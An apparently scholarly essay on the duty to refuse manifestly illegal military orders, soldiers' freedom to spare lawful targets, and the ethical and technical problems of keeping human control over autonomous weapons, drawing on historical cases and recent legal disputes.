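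### Kafr Qasim and the black flag

The best-known test of manifest illegality comes from an Israeli military court. On 29 October 1956, the day Israel invaded Egypt, Colonel Issachar Shadmi brought forward the evening curfew on Arab villages near the Jordanian border to five o'clock. Many villagers were working in fields and quarries and could not have heard about the change. Major Shmuel Malinki of the Border Police asked what should happen to them. By Malinki's account, Shadmi answered with an Arabic phrase used for the dead, "may God have mercy on him". Malinki passed on an order to shoot anyone found outside. At Kafr Qasim, a platoon stopped people as they came home on bicycles and trucks and killed nearly fifty of them, including women and children.

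Platoons in neighbouring villages received the same order from the same major, but their commanders told their men to hold fire or let the latecomers through, and very few people died there. So ordinary junior officers could see that the order was wrong within about an hour of receiving it, without legal advice.

In 1958 the court convicted eight of the eleven men on trial. Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that the illegality of such an order should fly "like a black flag" above it. He meant illegality that anyone could recognize without legal training, unless their eye was blind or their heart corrupt. The court sentenced Malinki to seventeen years in prison, but appeals and pardons shortened his and the others' sentences, and all eight were free by 1960. A separate court acquitted Shadmi of murder and fined him ten prutot, about a penny, for exceeding his authority over the curfew.

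Halevy's flag is a memorable image, but as a test it relies on the conscience of the person applying it, and the men who opened fire evidently did not recognize their order as unlawful. The convictions showed later Israeli soldiers that "I was ordered to" would not save them, but the early releases and Shadmi's fine suggested that the punishment might be light, and lightest for the senior officer.

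### My Lai

On 16 March 1968 an American infantry company entered the Vietnamese village of My Lai expecting to fight an enemy battalion, found almost nobody armed, and killed between 347 and 504 people. Lieutenant William Calley, a platoon leader, ordered his men to shoot groups of villagers and shot many himself. At his court-martial he said he had followed orders from his company commander, Captain Ernest Medina. Medina denied having ordered the killing of women and children, and another court-martial acquitted him.

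The judge told the jurors that even if they believed Calley's account of his orders, his defence failed if a man of ordinary sense and understanding would have known the orders were unlawful. In 1971 they convicted Calley of murdering at least 22 people. His lawyers argued on appeal that this test was unfair to soldiers of less than ordinary understanding, and that the court should have asked what a man of the most basic understanding would have known. The Court of Military Appeals ruled in 1973 that the wording made no difference, because nobody could think it lawful to kill infants and unarmed captives who offered no resistance. Calley spent about three and a half years in custody, mostly confined to his own quarters.

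Some of Calley's soldiers refused his orders. Robert Maples, a machine-gunner, testified that he refused Calley's order to fire on people in a ditch. His refusal kept him out of the crime, but others fired instead.

Hugh Thompson, a 24-year-old helicopter pilot, was flying over the village when he saw bodies in the ditch, and then soldiers walking towards villagers hiding in a bunker. He landed between the two groups and told his crew, Glenn Andreotta and Lawrence Colburn, to shoot the Americans if they opened fire on the villagers. He then persuaded the pilots of two larger helicopters to fly the villagers out. His crew also pulled a living child from the ditch. When he reported the killing, word to stop went down the chain of command.

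Nobody had ordered Thompson to kill anyone, although he is often described as a soldier who disobeyed. He came from a different unit and was not surrounded by the platoon's soldiers. He could also see the whole village at once and had a radio link to other officers. An army that wants its personnel to stop a crime in progress has reason to place some of them outside the unit that might commit it.

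### Petrov and the false alarm

On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet bunker that monitored satellites for signs of an American missile launch. The system reported one missile, and then four more. Petrov's job was to report attacks to his superiors, who would decide whether to retaliate, so he was not disobeying an order to fire when he told them it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warning.

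Petrov reasoned that the United States was unlikely to begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew that the warning system was new and that ground radar had detected nothing. He later put the chance that he was right at about even. He rejected a machine's output even though his training encouraged him to trust it. His superiors then reprimanded him for leaving his log incomplete. Petrov thought it helped that he had been educated as an engineer, while his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders.

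A right to refuse illegal orders would not have helped him, because reporting an attack in good faith is legal. He needed permission to doubt that an attack was happening. The case is therefore evidence that personnel should be responsive to facts, and it is more relevant to supervising automated systems than to the law of superior orders.

### What armed forces gain, and the case for strict obedience

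Military doctrine requires soldiers to refuse some orders, even though armies have obvious reasons to dislike refusal. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual requires service members to refuse "clearly illegal orders" to violate the law of war, such as orders to fire on shipwrecked people. The most straightforward reason armies want this is legal exposure. Commanders can be criminally liable for what they order and for crimes they should have prevented, so a subordinate's refusal protects everyone higher in the chain of command.

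Defenders of strict obedience answer that military lawyers protect a modern army from unlawful orders better than a private's conscience does, because they review plans and targets in advance and have more information than anybody at the front. They add that soldiers who judge legality for themselves are usually wrong. In 2010 Terrence Lakin, an American army doctor, refused to deploy to Afghanistan because he doubted that Barack Obama was eligible to be president. A court-martial sentenced him to six months in prison and dismissed him from the army. Michael New, a medic, refused in 1995 to wear United Nations insignia, arguing that the order was illegal. He received a bad-conduct discharge, and the appeal courts held that the judge, not the military jury, decides whether an order was lawful.

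Neither man's order was close to being manifestly unlawful, so these convictions do not count against a duty to refuse that is confined to manifest crimes. They do show why orders are presumed lawful, since otherwise any soldier who disliked a deployment could demand a trial of the policy behind it. Legal review is not enough either, because a lawyer may not be present when an unlawful order is given, as none was at the ditch in My Lai.

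Subordinates may also notice that a commander is making a mistake. In *Breaking Ranks* (2010), an article in the Pentagon's *Joint Force Quarterly*, Marine Lieutenant Colonel Andrew Milburn argued that an officer must sometimes disobey even a legal order, when obeying would gravely harm the country, the armed forces or the troops under him. He did not think that resigning or complaining in private was always enough.

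This claim goes much further than Rule 154 and is harder to defend. The political scientist Peter Feaver holds that in a democracy civilian leaders have a right to be wrong. If officers may veto any lawful policy they think disastrous, voters no longer control the army. A subordinate also sees only part of a battle, and an attack that looks pointless from one ridge may be drawing the enemy away from another. He can usually get a mistaken order corrected without refusing it, by reporting what he sees and asking the commander to confirm, as the patrol leader did when the children appeared. But asking was not enough at Kafr Qasim, where Malinki asked the right question, got a monstrous answer, and passed the order on.

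A further reason comes from mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaving them to decide how. The US Army's doctrine, *Mission Command* (2019), makes "disciplined initiative" one of its principles, because radios fail and plans go out of date. General Mark Milley, then the army's chief of staff, went further in a 2017 speech and called for "disciplined disobedience". He gave the example of an officer who is ordered to seize one hill in order to destroy the enemy, but finds the enemy on the next hill. Milley wanted the officer to disobey the literal order to achieve its purpose.

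Mission command gives soldiers practice in judging orders for themselves, but it does not necessarily prepare them to refuse crimes. Unlike the officer on the hill, who disobeys to achieve what his commander wants, the gunner who spares the children defies his commander's purpose. If that purpose is criminal, initiative makes subordinates more useful to the commander, because they will work out ways to achieve it without detailed instructions. The Australian patrols that Brereton investigated had a great deal of freedom and used some of it to hide murders. Strict obedience also has a practical advantage, because artillery and aircraft can fire close to friendly troops only if those troops are where their orders put them.

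The last reason is public legitimacy. In May 2007 General David Petraeus, who commanded the coalition forces in Iraq, wrote to his troops about the army's 2006 survey of misconduct there. He was particularly troubled by how few would report a comrade. He told them that the war depended on winning over the population, and that Iraqis had to see that the Americans held the moral high ground. The army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual had made the same point, citing French torture in Algeria as a warning.

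Enforcing the duty to refuse unlawful orders can also reduce an army's legitimacy at home. After Calley's conviction in 1971, Gallup found that 79 per cent of Americans disapproved of the verdict, many of them because they thought he had taken the blame for his superiors. Members of Congress attacked Thompson, and the army did not decorate him properly for My Lai until 1998. Refusing an elected government's order can also look partisan, and an army loses legitimacy when half the country regards it as partisan. That is one reason to keep the duty narrow and apply it the same way whoever is in office.

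These arguments support a duty to refuse manifest crimes much better than they support a general licence to disobey. Most soldiers never receive a manifestly criminal order, so this duty barely reduces obedience, whereas a single massacre can do an army great harm.

### Whether soldiers refuse

A duty to refuse is of little use if soldiers do not act on it. Emilie Caspar, a Belgian neuroscientist, has studied how following orders affects people's sense of agency, the feeling that they cause their own actions. In her experiments, one participant can earn a few cents by pressing a key that gives another a mildly painful electric shock. Sometimes the participant chooses freely, and sometimes an experimenter gives the order. A tone follows each press, and the participant estimates the delay. People tend to perceive a shorter delay after an action they experience as their own, so a longer estimate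 suggests a weaker sense of agency.

In a 2016 study by Caspar and her colleagues, civilians estimated longer intervals when following orders than when choosing freely, and brain recordings showed a weaker response to the tone. Their study of the Belgian military, published in *Nature Communications* in 2020, compared officer cadets at different stages of training with privates and civilians. Junior cadets had a reduced sense of agency even when they chose freely. Privates showed the same reduction, but senior cadets, whose training had taught them to take responsibility for their decisions, did not.

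This is at most tentative evidence that armies can teach responsibility along with obedience. The groups were small, and the researchers compared different people instead of following the same ones through their careers. The senior cadets may have differed from the start, or the group may have changed as others dropped out. The experiment also measured perception of time rather than refusal, and a soldier with a strong sense of agency may feel fully responsible for a killing and still carry it out.

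In June 2025 Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso of the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty American troops about unlawful orders. Four in five recognised a duty to disobey some orders, while 9 per cent said they would obey any order, 9 per cent did not know and 2 per cent declined to comment. When asked for examples in their own words, 26 per cent mentioned harming civilians.

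These figures show that most of the troops know the rule, but they are weak evidence of what the same people would do under pressure from an officer. When the researchers asked the troops about a hypothetical order to bomb a civilian city, a majority said they would carry it out, although fewer said so if they had first answered questions about unlawful orders. This suggests that many soldiers accept the duty in general but fail to recognise when it applies, and that a reminder helps some of them.

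The historical record is a better guide to behaviour, and it is discouraging. In July 1942 Major Wilhelm Trapp, who commanded a German reserve police battalion in occupied Poland, told his men that they were to shoot the Jews of Józefów and that any of the older men who did not feel up to it could step out. The historian Christopher Browning, in *Ordinary Men* (1992), found that about a dozen of some five hundred did so at once, though more dropped out after the shooting started. The historian David Kitterman examined 85 documented cases of Germans who refused to execute civilians or prisoners and found none who were killed by the regime for refusing. A moral choice was possible, in the words of Principle IV, but most of the men in Trapp's battalion did not refuse. They appear to have feared looking weak in front of the others at least as much as they feared punishment.

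### The American dispute of 2025 and 2026

On 2 September 2025 the United States began sinking boats in the Caribbean, and later in the eastern Pacific, that it said were carrying drugs. The strikes had killed more than a hundred people by the end of the year. The administration claims to be in an armed conflict with drug cartels, which would make the crews lawful targets. Most outside experts on the law of war reject that claim, and if they are right, the strikes are killings of criminal suspects. Cole (2026) noted in *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth's bid to punish Mark Kelly* that the doubters included allies such as Britain and the commander of US Southern Command, the headquarters for the region.

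A soldier who receives an order to strike one of these boats is in the middle row of the table at best. The Justice Department has reportedly advised in a classified opinion that the strikes are lawful and that the personnel who carry them out need not fear prosecution. The soldier would have difficulty convincing a court-martial that the order was manifestly unlawful when the government's lawyers had approved it.

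Two men survived the first strike and were clinging to the wreckage when a second strike killed them. The Law of War Manual uses an order to fire on the shipwrecked as its example of a clearly illegal order. But the second strike did not look clearly illegal to every member of Congress who watched the video. Some Republicans said the men were trying to right the boat and save its cargo, and so were still taking part in the fight, while Democrats saw two helpless people. Admiral Frank Bradley, who ordered the second strike, defended it as lawful.

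On 18 November 2025, before that second strike became public, six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the armed forces or the intelligence agencies released a 90-second video. They told service members that they could and must refuse illegal orders, but did not name any particular order. Critics said that this left troops to guess, and that a soldier who guessed wrong would be the one facing trial. President Trump called the video seditious behaviour "punishable by DEATH".

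On 5 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, censured Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, a retired navy captain, and began proceedings to reduce his retired rank and pay. According to News From The States, Kelly was the only one of the six still subject to military justice. In the letter of censure, quoted in NTD's *Appeals Court Appears Likely to Reject Hegseth’s Claim Against Sen. Kelly*, Hegseth accused him of having "counseled disobedience" and "undermined the chain of command". Kelly sued a week later. In February a grand jury in Washington declined to indict the six lawmakers, and on 12 February Judge Richard Leon blocked Kelly's punishment while the lawsuit continued. Military Times' *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Kelly’s punishment for unlawful orders video* (2026) reports that Leon found the punishment violated Kelly's right to free speech and threatened the liberties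 of millions of military retirees.

The government appealed. At the hearing on 7 May, Judge Nina Pillard said that the naval academy at Annapolis teaches every student what Kelly had said, and she and Judge Florence Pan seemed ready to rule for him. Judge Karen Henderson was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. According to Foretek's (2026) *Judges Clash On Whether Kelly Urged Order Disobedience*, the judges disagreed over whether Kelly had ever told troops to disobey lawful orders. Hegseth based his case on public statements Kelly had made over several months, in which, according to the Pentagon, Kelly called lawful operations illegal. States United's *Kelly v. Hegseth* describes an earlier brief in which forty-one former military leaders, including former secretaries of the army and navy, supported Kelly and argued that the punishment would discourage veterans from joining public debate.

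According to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026), Leon's order was still in force on 14 September 2026, and Hegseth could not proceed unless a court overturned or changed it.

Neither side in this case denies that soldiers must refuse illegal orders. Hegseth said in 2016, as a television commentator, that the military would not follow unlawful orders from its commander-in-chief. The courts are deciding what a retired officer may say in public, and a victory for Kelly would not protect a drone operator who refused to attack a boat. That operator would face a court-martial, where the judge could begin by inferring that the order was lawful.

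## Choosing not to fire when the law permits it

George Orwell was fighting Franco's side in the Spanish Civil War when a man jumped out of the enemy trench and ran along the top of it in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed. But he wrote that he held his fire partly because of the trousers, since he had come to shoot at "Fascists" and the man was visibly a fellow creature.

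Orwell could lawfully have shot the man. An enemy soldier is a lawful target even while running, sleeping or taking a bath, unless he surrenders, is captured or is too badly hurt to fight. A soldier must refuse an order to kill children, but Orwell had no legal duty to spare the runner. He was using his discretion not to fire, which is a soldier's freedom to spare someone the law permits him to attack.

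The freedom not to fire exists because the law of war forbids some attacks and permits others, but never requires any. An army that may lawfully bomb a barracks can leave it standing for any reason. But a soldier's superiors can take this freedom away from him. If an officer had ordered Orwell to shoot the runner, the order would have been lawful and holding his fire would have been disobedience. A soldier therefore has this discretion only where his orders leave the choice to him, and otherwise it belongs to whoever gives the orders.

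### Shany and Shereshevsky's argument

Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky, two Israeli professors of international law, base a case against autonomous weapons on the freedom not to fire when the law permits it. In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), they suppose that a machine can tell soldiers from civilians and weigh incidental harm at least as well as people can, which most critics of the weapons deny. They then ask whether anything would still be wrong with using it.

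They next assume that the law permits attacks but does not require them, so a person holding a weapon can always decline to use it, whether out of pity, on principle or on a whim. An autonomous weapon without human control leaves no such option. They define control as a person's ability to intervene during the attack, so choosing the target profile and launching the weapon do not count. After launch, the weapon attacks whatever fits its profile, and neither the person who sent it nor the person under attack can reasonably expect anything else.

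Shany and Shereshevsky draw two conclusions. The first is that autonomous weapons could increase killing, because they could apply all the force the law allows to every lawful target, all the time, whereas armies have always left some lawful targets alone. The second concerns agency, the capacity to choose what one does. They draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that an autonomous person is part author of his own life. They argue that human dignity includes the belief that one's fate is still open, and that a battle fought by machines takes this belief away from both sides.

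How many people autonomous weapons kill depends on how commanders set them up. A commander can load a target profile much narrower than the law requires, such as only tanks driving towards the front, and the weapon will then leave many lawful targets alone. But it can't make an exception that nobody thought of beforehand, such as sparing a soldier because he is holding up his trousers.

The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus had already made a similar point about agency in *What's so bad about killer robots?* (2016). In a passage that Shany and Shereshevsky quote, he writes that a killer robot lacks "the ability to do otherwise", which here means the ability to put its gun down instead of shooting, for example out of pity for the man in front of it.

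None of these writers thinks the loss of choice is decisive. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a weapon could be worth that loss if it greatly reduced suffering, and they want states to prove this when they review the legality of a new weapon. They admit that no existing rule of the law of war expressly requires human control, but find more support in human rights law. In its 2019 comment on the right to life, the United Nations Human Rights Committee said that weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult questions. The comment asks states to establish that such weapons are lawful before using them, but does not declare them unlawful. Shany sat on the committee when it adopted the comment.

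### How it differs from neighbouring arguments

The argument from compassion is that soldiers, unlike machines, sometimes feel for the people they are about to kill. This argument works only if compassion does more good than fear and hatred do harm. Shany and Shereshevsky think it has some merit but try not to depend on it, so they would value a soldier's decision to hold fire even if he couldn't explain it.

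The dignity argument usually rests on a machine's inability to understand what a life is worth. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, helped make it prominent. In his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), he suggested that robots should not have the power of life and death over people. He later argued that a machine reduces its target to an object, and that the target loses any chance, however slim, of appealing to the attacker's humanity. Shany and Shereshevsky also appeal to dignity, but they locate it instead in the ability to choose and in knowing that others can choose.

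In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, attacks the usual version of this argument. He points out that a bomber crew at 25,000 feet has no more sense of the people below as individuals than a machine would. The victim of a missile can't tell whether a person or a program chose him. Heller adds that some people might even prefer to be targeted by a machine, since it would spare them the anguish of seeing that somebody could show mercy and won't.

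Leveringhaus (2022) agrees with much of this but does not base his own argument on dignity. *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* compares a machine that picks one enemy soldier out of three with a mortar shell that happens to hit one of them. Each victim died because he was a combatant in the wrong place, so if the shell did not violate its victim's dignity, neither did the machine. He argues instead that killing is rarely desirable even when it is permissible. Rights do not cover everything that matters morally, and a soldier who spares an enemy does something good that he did not owe that enemy.

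Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti base their argument on the duties of officials. *An Administrative Law Approach to the Problem of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014) describes modern war as a kind of administrative action, comparable to other things governments do to individuals. Their later book chapter, *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, concludes that states owe the people they target a proper exercise of discretion. A machine cannot provide it, because people fixed its deliberation in advance.

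Lieblich and Benvenisti treat discretion as a duty, whereas Shany and Shereshevsky treat it as a freedom. An official with this duty must consider each case and decide it on relevant grounds, so sparing a man on a whim would fulfil it poorly. The duty is also hard to reconcile with military orders. In *The Soldier as an Autonomous Weapon*, Bassok (2020) objects that Lieblich and Benvenisti misunderstand what an order is. Bassok argues that an order relieves the soldier of weighing the reasons himself, and that he must refuse it only when it is manifestly unlawful. On that view, a soldier under orders is more like an autonomous weapon than most critics of these weapons would want to accept.

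### Heller's objection from real soldiers

Heller thinks critics of autonomous weapons compare them with a soldier who does not exist, one who sees clearly, reasons well and keeps his temper. He cites an experiment by Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues in which police officers had to decide whether to shoot suspects who were armed or surrendering. Making the officers anxious almost doubled their rate of wrong decisions, to nearly 20 per cent. Another team tested Army Rangers and Navy SEALs during exercises that deprived them of sleep and simulated the stress of combat, and found that the exercises impaired their thinking more than alcohol intoxication would have.

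Heller doubts that mercy makes up for this. He quotes an estimate that 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq came from misidentification, which compassion cannot prevent because the soldier believes he is shooting at an enemy. He also uses the Vietnam firing rate of about 90 per cent to argue that nearly as many soldiers will kill when the law allows it. But a firing rate doesn't measure how often soldiers who shot at some enemies spared others. It would count Orwell as a soldier who fired, even though he let one man go.

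Mercy can also get people killed. At Anzio in 1944, British soldiers saw a German who was enjoying the spring weather and had not noticed that he was exposed. They argued about whether to kill him and decided to frighten him away. Their sergeant objected that the German's friends would now learn where the British trenches were. Heller agrees with the sergeant and adds that the German might have gone on to murder prisoners, though he might equally have deserted. The sergeant's objection is stronger, because the soldiers could have foreseen the danger to their own unit.

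Armed forces have less reason to want soldiers free to spare lawful targets than to want soldiers who refuse to commit crimes. A massacre damages the army that commits it, whereas sparing a lawful target usually helps the enemy a little. Leveringhaus writes, in a 2016 article quoted by Heller, that keeping a sense of pity or mercy is unlikely to stop a military from functioning effectively. He is probably right as long as soldiers seldom act on it, but that only shows that armies can tolerate mercy, not that they have a reason to want it.

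Shany and Shereshevsky reply to Heller that their case rests on choice, so they need not show that soldiers' emotions do more good than harm. This answers the narrow claim that compassion is unreliable, but not the practical problem that a soldier who is free to let a running man go is also able to shoot him after he has surrendered. Since Shany and Shereshevsky grant that machines may follow the law better than people do, they have to accept that keeping human soldiers could lead to more civilian deaths. They disagree with Heller mainly about how many such deaths would outweigh the loss of choice, and they give no number.

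Most of Heller's objection would not apply if the machine could attack only targets that fit its profile, and the human supervisor could cancel attacks but not add them. An angry supervisor could then kill only people the machine would have attacked anyway. His prejudices could still affect whom he spared, and he would need enough time and information to use his veto. Even so, this arrangement would preserve a soldier's discretion to show mercy while removing much of his discretion to do harm.

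### A weapon that spares at random

An autonomous weapon could be programmed to find lawful human targets and spare one in ten at random. It would then use less force than the law permits. Nobody could know beforehand whether a particular target would die, and he would have grounds for hope. If the designers set the share high enough, the weapon would spare more people than soldiers do.

This weapon does quite well on the tests of open outcomes and hope, yet it seems to miss the point of Orwell's story entirely. Neither Shany and Shereshevsky nor Leveringhaus seems to have replied to the case directly. *Programmed to Obey* comes closest, conceding that machines built to imitate human restraint would weaken the argument from the law's permissive structure. The effect of such machines on the argument from agency is less clear, because a program would still govern each act of restraint. Leveringhaus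 could answer similarly. He already accepts that nobody can predict which enemy an autonomous weapon will pick, and he doesn't count this unpredictability as human agency.

So the objection has to be that no person makes the choice. But then it matters why a person's choice is valuable, and Shany and Shereshevsky say that even a whim is enough. The target would find it hard to tell a whim from a random number. Orwell, however, saw something about the man and responded to it. Michael Walzer, the American philosopher who made the story famous in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), explains it this way. He collected several accounts of soldiers who would not shoot an enemy who was bathing, smoking or otherwise off his guard, and he thought they had recognised somebody whose life was worth as much as their own.

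Walzer's explanation gives a good reason to prefer Orwell to the random number. But it depends on recognising a fellow creature, which fear and anger interfere with. That recognition is also close to compassion, which Shany and Shereshevsky hoped to do without. Including it makes their argument more persuasive but also more open to Heller's criticism.

### Artillery crews who never see the target

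An artillery crew fires at coordinates without seeing the people there, so it cannot choose to spare a man because he is holding up his trousers. Heller lists many such weapons and tactics, including rockets that fly fifty miles, barrages that fill an area with fire, and the Mark 46 torpedo, which has been in service since the 1960s and seeks out any submarine within range. He argues that if armies may use these, autonomous weapons cannot be unacceptable because they leave no one a last chance to see the target and show mercy.

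Leveringhaus answers a version of this objection that concerns high-altitude bombing. The pilot can't see anyone but still has to decide whether to press the button, whereas nobody is left to decide anything once an autonomous weapon is under way. He accepts that many established weapons are morally worse than people assume because they leave a human almost no chance to intervene. Shany and Shereshevsky mention in passing that it is harder to say what sets human targeting apart when a soldier attacks coordinates from a distant headquarters, but they don't develop the point or discuss artillery.

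Pressing the button does not separate the cases as cleanly as Leveringhaus needs, because somebody also has to launch the autonomous weapon and can refuse. The better distinction is how much can change after the last human choice. A shell lands within a minute or two on a place that somebody picked because of what was there, whereas a loitering weapon may strike hours later at something that had not arrived when it took off. Artillery also often has an observer who watches the target and can call a halt between rounds, so he may have discretion even when the gun crew has none. An unobserved barrage fired into an area where the enemy might be has little advantage over the autonomous weapon in this respect.

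### Decision-support systems

Shany and Shereshevsky do not extend their objection to decision-support systems. Even if officers defer heavily to such software, they say, an officer does so because he thinks the machine is better at judging whether a target is lawful. He can still ask the separate question of whether to spare a lawful target, and deciding to follow the machine every time is also a choice.

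They add that the formal ability to choose is what matters. Soldiers act under orders, peer pressure and fear, and courts still hold them responsible for their actions. An officer who feels pressure to accept a recommendation is also responsible and can still refuse it, so the person he is targeting has some hope of being spared.

This is consistent, but it sets a very low standard. An officer who glances at a list and accepts every target could have spared any of them. Formally his agency is intact, yet he attacks everyone an autonomous weapon would have attacked with the same list. Shany and Shereshevsky themselves warn that software which finds targets quickly could greatly increase the suffering in a war. Their distinction therefore holds for the argument from agency but not for the one about the amount of killing. An autonomous weapon with a cancel button that its supervisor never has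 time to press would also meet a standard of formal choice.

The officer also cannot see the target the way Orwell saw the man he chose not to shoot. A recommendation may consist of a name, a location and a probability, all of which bear on whether the target is lawful. To spare somebody for another reason, the officer would have to see something about him that such a recommendation does not include.

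## How an autonomous weapon can escape its commander's control

A commander who launches an autonomous weapon may know less about what it will attack than an officer who approves a name and a location on a target list. What the commander does know goes out of date while the weapon is in the air.

### One attack from launch to impact

The commander now sends a loitering munition after the ammunition truck instead of the patrol. At two o'clock his staff have an hour-old photograph of the truck on a valley road. They load a description of its shape and heat, mark out a square of five by five kilometres around the road, and set the aircraft to search for up to two hours. In Article 36's terms, the commander has specified a "what" instead of a "where and when", though he can check the map for farms and schools inside the square.

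The aircraft arrives at 2:20 and starts to circle. The commander does not know when or where in those twenty-five square kilometres it will strike, or which truck it will hit. Two others of the same make are in the valley, and one belongs to a grain merchant. At 2:40 the enemy unloads the last of the ammunition and returns the truck to the villager who owns it. The truck is no longer a military objective, but it looks the same as it did in the photograph. At 3:10 the camera detects a truck that fits the description, and the aircraft dives at it.

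The commander can learn about the unloading only if somebody sees and reports it. He can act on the report only if his radio still reaches the aircraft, and once the dive begins he has a few seconds to do so.

Armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons in ways that let commanders keep control. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), they generally use them against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains why such weapons are easier to control. A sailor standing near a gun that shoots down missiles knows roughly where it will fire, can see when the surroundings change, and can switch it off. He also understands what will trigger it, because its target profile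 contains little besides projectiles in the sky.

In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) catalogued 24 models of loitering munition that at least 16 states had acquired. Manufacturers advertise that, for most of these models, an operator must approve each strike over a two-way radio link and can abort it. The Harpy is the best-known exception. But advertisements are poor evidence of what happens in combat, and Bode and Watts found too little public information to tell how much control operators have.

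### Target descriptions that fit civilians

A weapon that attacks whatever fits its target description will attack civilians if the description fits them, as with the grain merchant's truck. The problem is worse when the targets are people, because sensors often cannot detect what makes a person a lawful target. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) argues that detecting a firearm would not be enough to make its holder a valid target, even combined with his clothes, gestures and location. Some shepherds and policemen carry rifles, and a soldier too badly wounded to fight may still be lying beside his rifle.

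The best-documented case so far involves software choosing an object to attack. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall near a petrol station and killed three civilians, including a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets. Kramer (2026) reports in the New York Times investigation *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that operators had sent the drone to that station but left the software to pick the exact target there, most likely a propane tank. Investigators found no antenna on the drone, but they did find a small commercial computer made by Nvidia. It held pictures of the terrain for navigation and, Ukrainian officials said, code that showed what kinds of object the drone would attack.

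Nvidia confirmed the model of the computer from photographs, but students and hobbyists buy the same one. The missing antenna suggests autonomy, though a drone flying to preset coordinates would not need one either. So the case for autonomy depends heavily on the code, which Ukrainian officials have described but outsiders have not checked.

If the officials are right, somebody had trained the software to attack propane tanks, so it did not mistake the tank for a military target. Local air defence officers told Kramer that Russia had been aiming at petrol stations in these trials. The people who chose the target are therefore at least as much to blame for the deaths as the drone's autonomy. The autonomy removed the last chance for a person to see Bubynets running and turn the drone away. It is doubtful whether a Russian pilot would have done so, since piloted drones have killed many Ukrainian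 civilians.

### Conditions unlike the training data

The older Harpy compares radar signals with a library that people wrote. Newer weapons use machine learning. Engineers show the software thousands of labelled images, and it derives its own rules for telling a military truck from a tractor. Those rules can fail when the weapon meets something the images did not cover, such as snow, smoke or an unfamiliar camera angle. Engineers call this brittleness. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that it can appear even in places the training images did cover. For example, an army that tests and adjusts a weapon only in temperate Europe may tune the software so closely to Europe that it performs worse in the tropics.

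The example of software that learned in forests and then misidentifies vehicles in the desert is hypothetical, but the US Air Force has seen something similar in a real test. Defense One reported in 2021 that engineers had trained an experimental system to find a single missile from a slanted angle, then gave it pictures of several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson said it was right about 25 per cent of the time while rating its own confidence at 90 per cent. The confidence rating matters more for control, because a supervisor can allow for a system that reports doubt, but this one gave no warning. The test revealed the fault before anybody attached the system to a weapon.

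A weapon whose software keeps learning after launch would be even harder to predict. The ICRC (2026) argues that a user could not understand or predict such a weapon, and that it might be indiscriminate by nature. As far as public evidence shows, this danger is still theoretical. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert whom Kramer interviewed, described the Zaporizhzhia drone as "a preprogrammed tool", which suggests that its training ended before takeoff.

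### How an accurate system can be mostly wrong

Even when a system works exactly as its makers promise, most of the objects it flags as targets can be something else if real targets are rare. Suppose a weapon examines 1,000 objects in a district, 10 of which are military targets. If it detects 90 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else, it will flag 9 targets and about 20 other objects.

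Of 1,000 objects, 10 are targets. The system flags 9 of them, along with 2 per cent of the other 990 objects, or about 20. Only 9 of its roughly 29 flags, or 31 per cent, are therefore correct. A munition that dives on the first object it flags will hit the wrong thing more often than not, including rocks, wrecks and tractors with people on them.

If 100 of the 1,000 objects are targets, the same system flags 90 of the targets and 18 (2 per cent) of the other 900 objects, so 83 per cent of its flags are right.

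| Targets among 1,000 objects | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 20 | 31 per cent |
| 100 | 90 | 18 | 83 per cent |
| 500 | 450 | 10 | 98 per cent |

The system is the same in every row. A manufacturer who tests it on a range where half the objects are targets can truthfully report that 98 per cent of its flags were correct, and a commander who reads that figure may then send it to a district like the one in the first row. The enemy may also drive away after launch. If all 10 targets leave the district, the system will still wrongly flag about 20 objects.

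Engineers can make the system stricter, but it will then miss more targets. To raise the share of correct flags from 31 to 83 per cent in the district with 10 targets, without missing more of them, they would have to cut the rate at which the system wrongly flags non-targets from 2 to about 0.2 per cent. These figures are invented, and real error rates vary with weather, sensor and target, but the arithmetic applies to any detector. This is one reason autonomous weapons are safer at sea, where a fast object flying at a warship is very likely to be a missile, than over a village.

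### Jamming

An enemy can cut a commander off from an autonomous weapon by jamming its radio link. When an ordinary remotely piloted drone is jammed, the pilot loses the video feed and the attack usually fails. An autonomous weapon may be able to continue its attack without its human supervisor. Designers can program it to break off when it loses the link, but then anyone with a jammer can defeat it. If they program it to carry on instead, the commander loses the power to recall it in battles against well-equipped enemies, where jamming is most likely.

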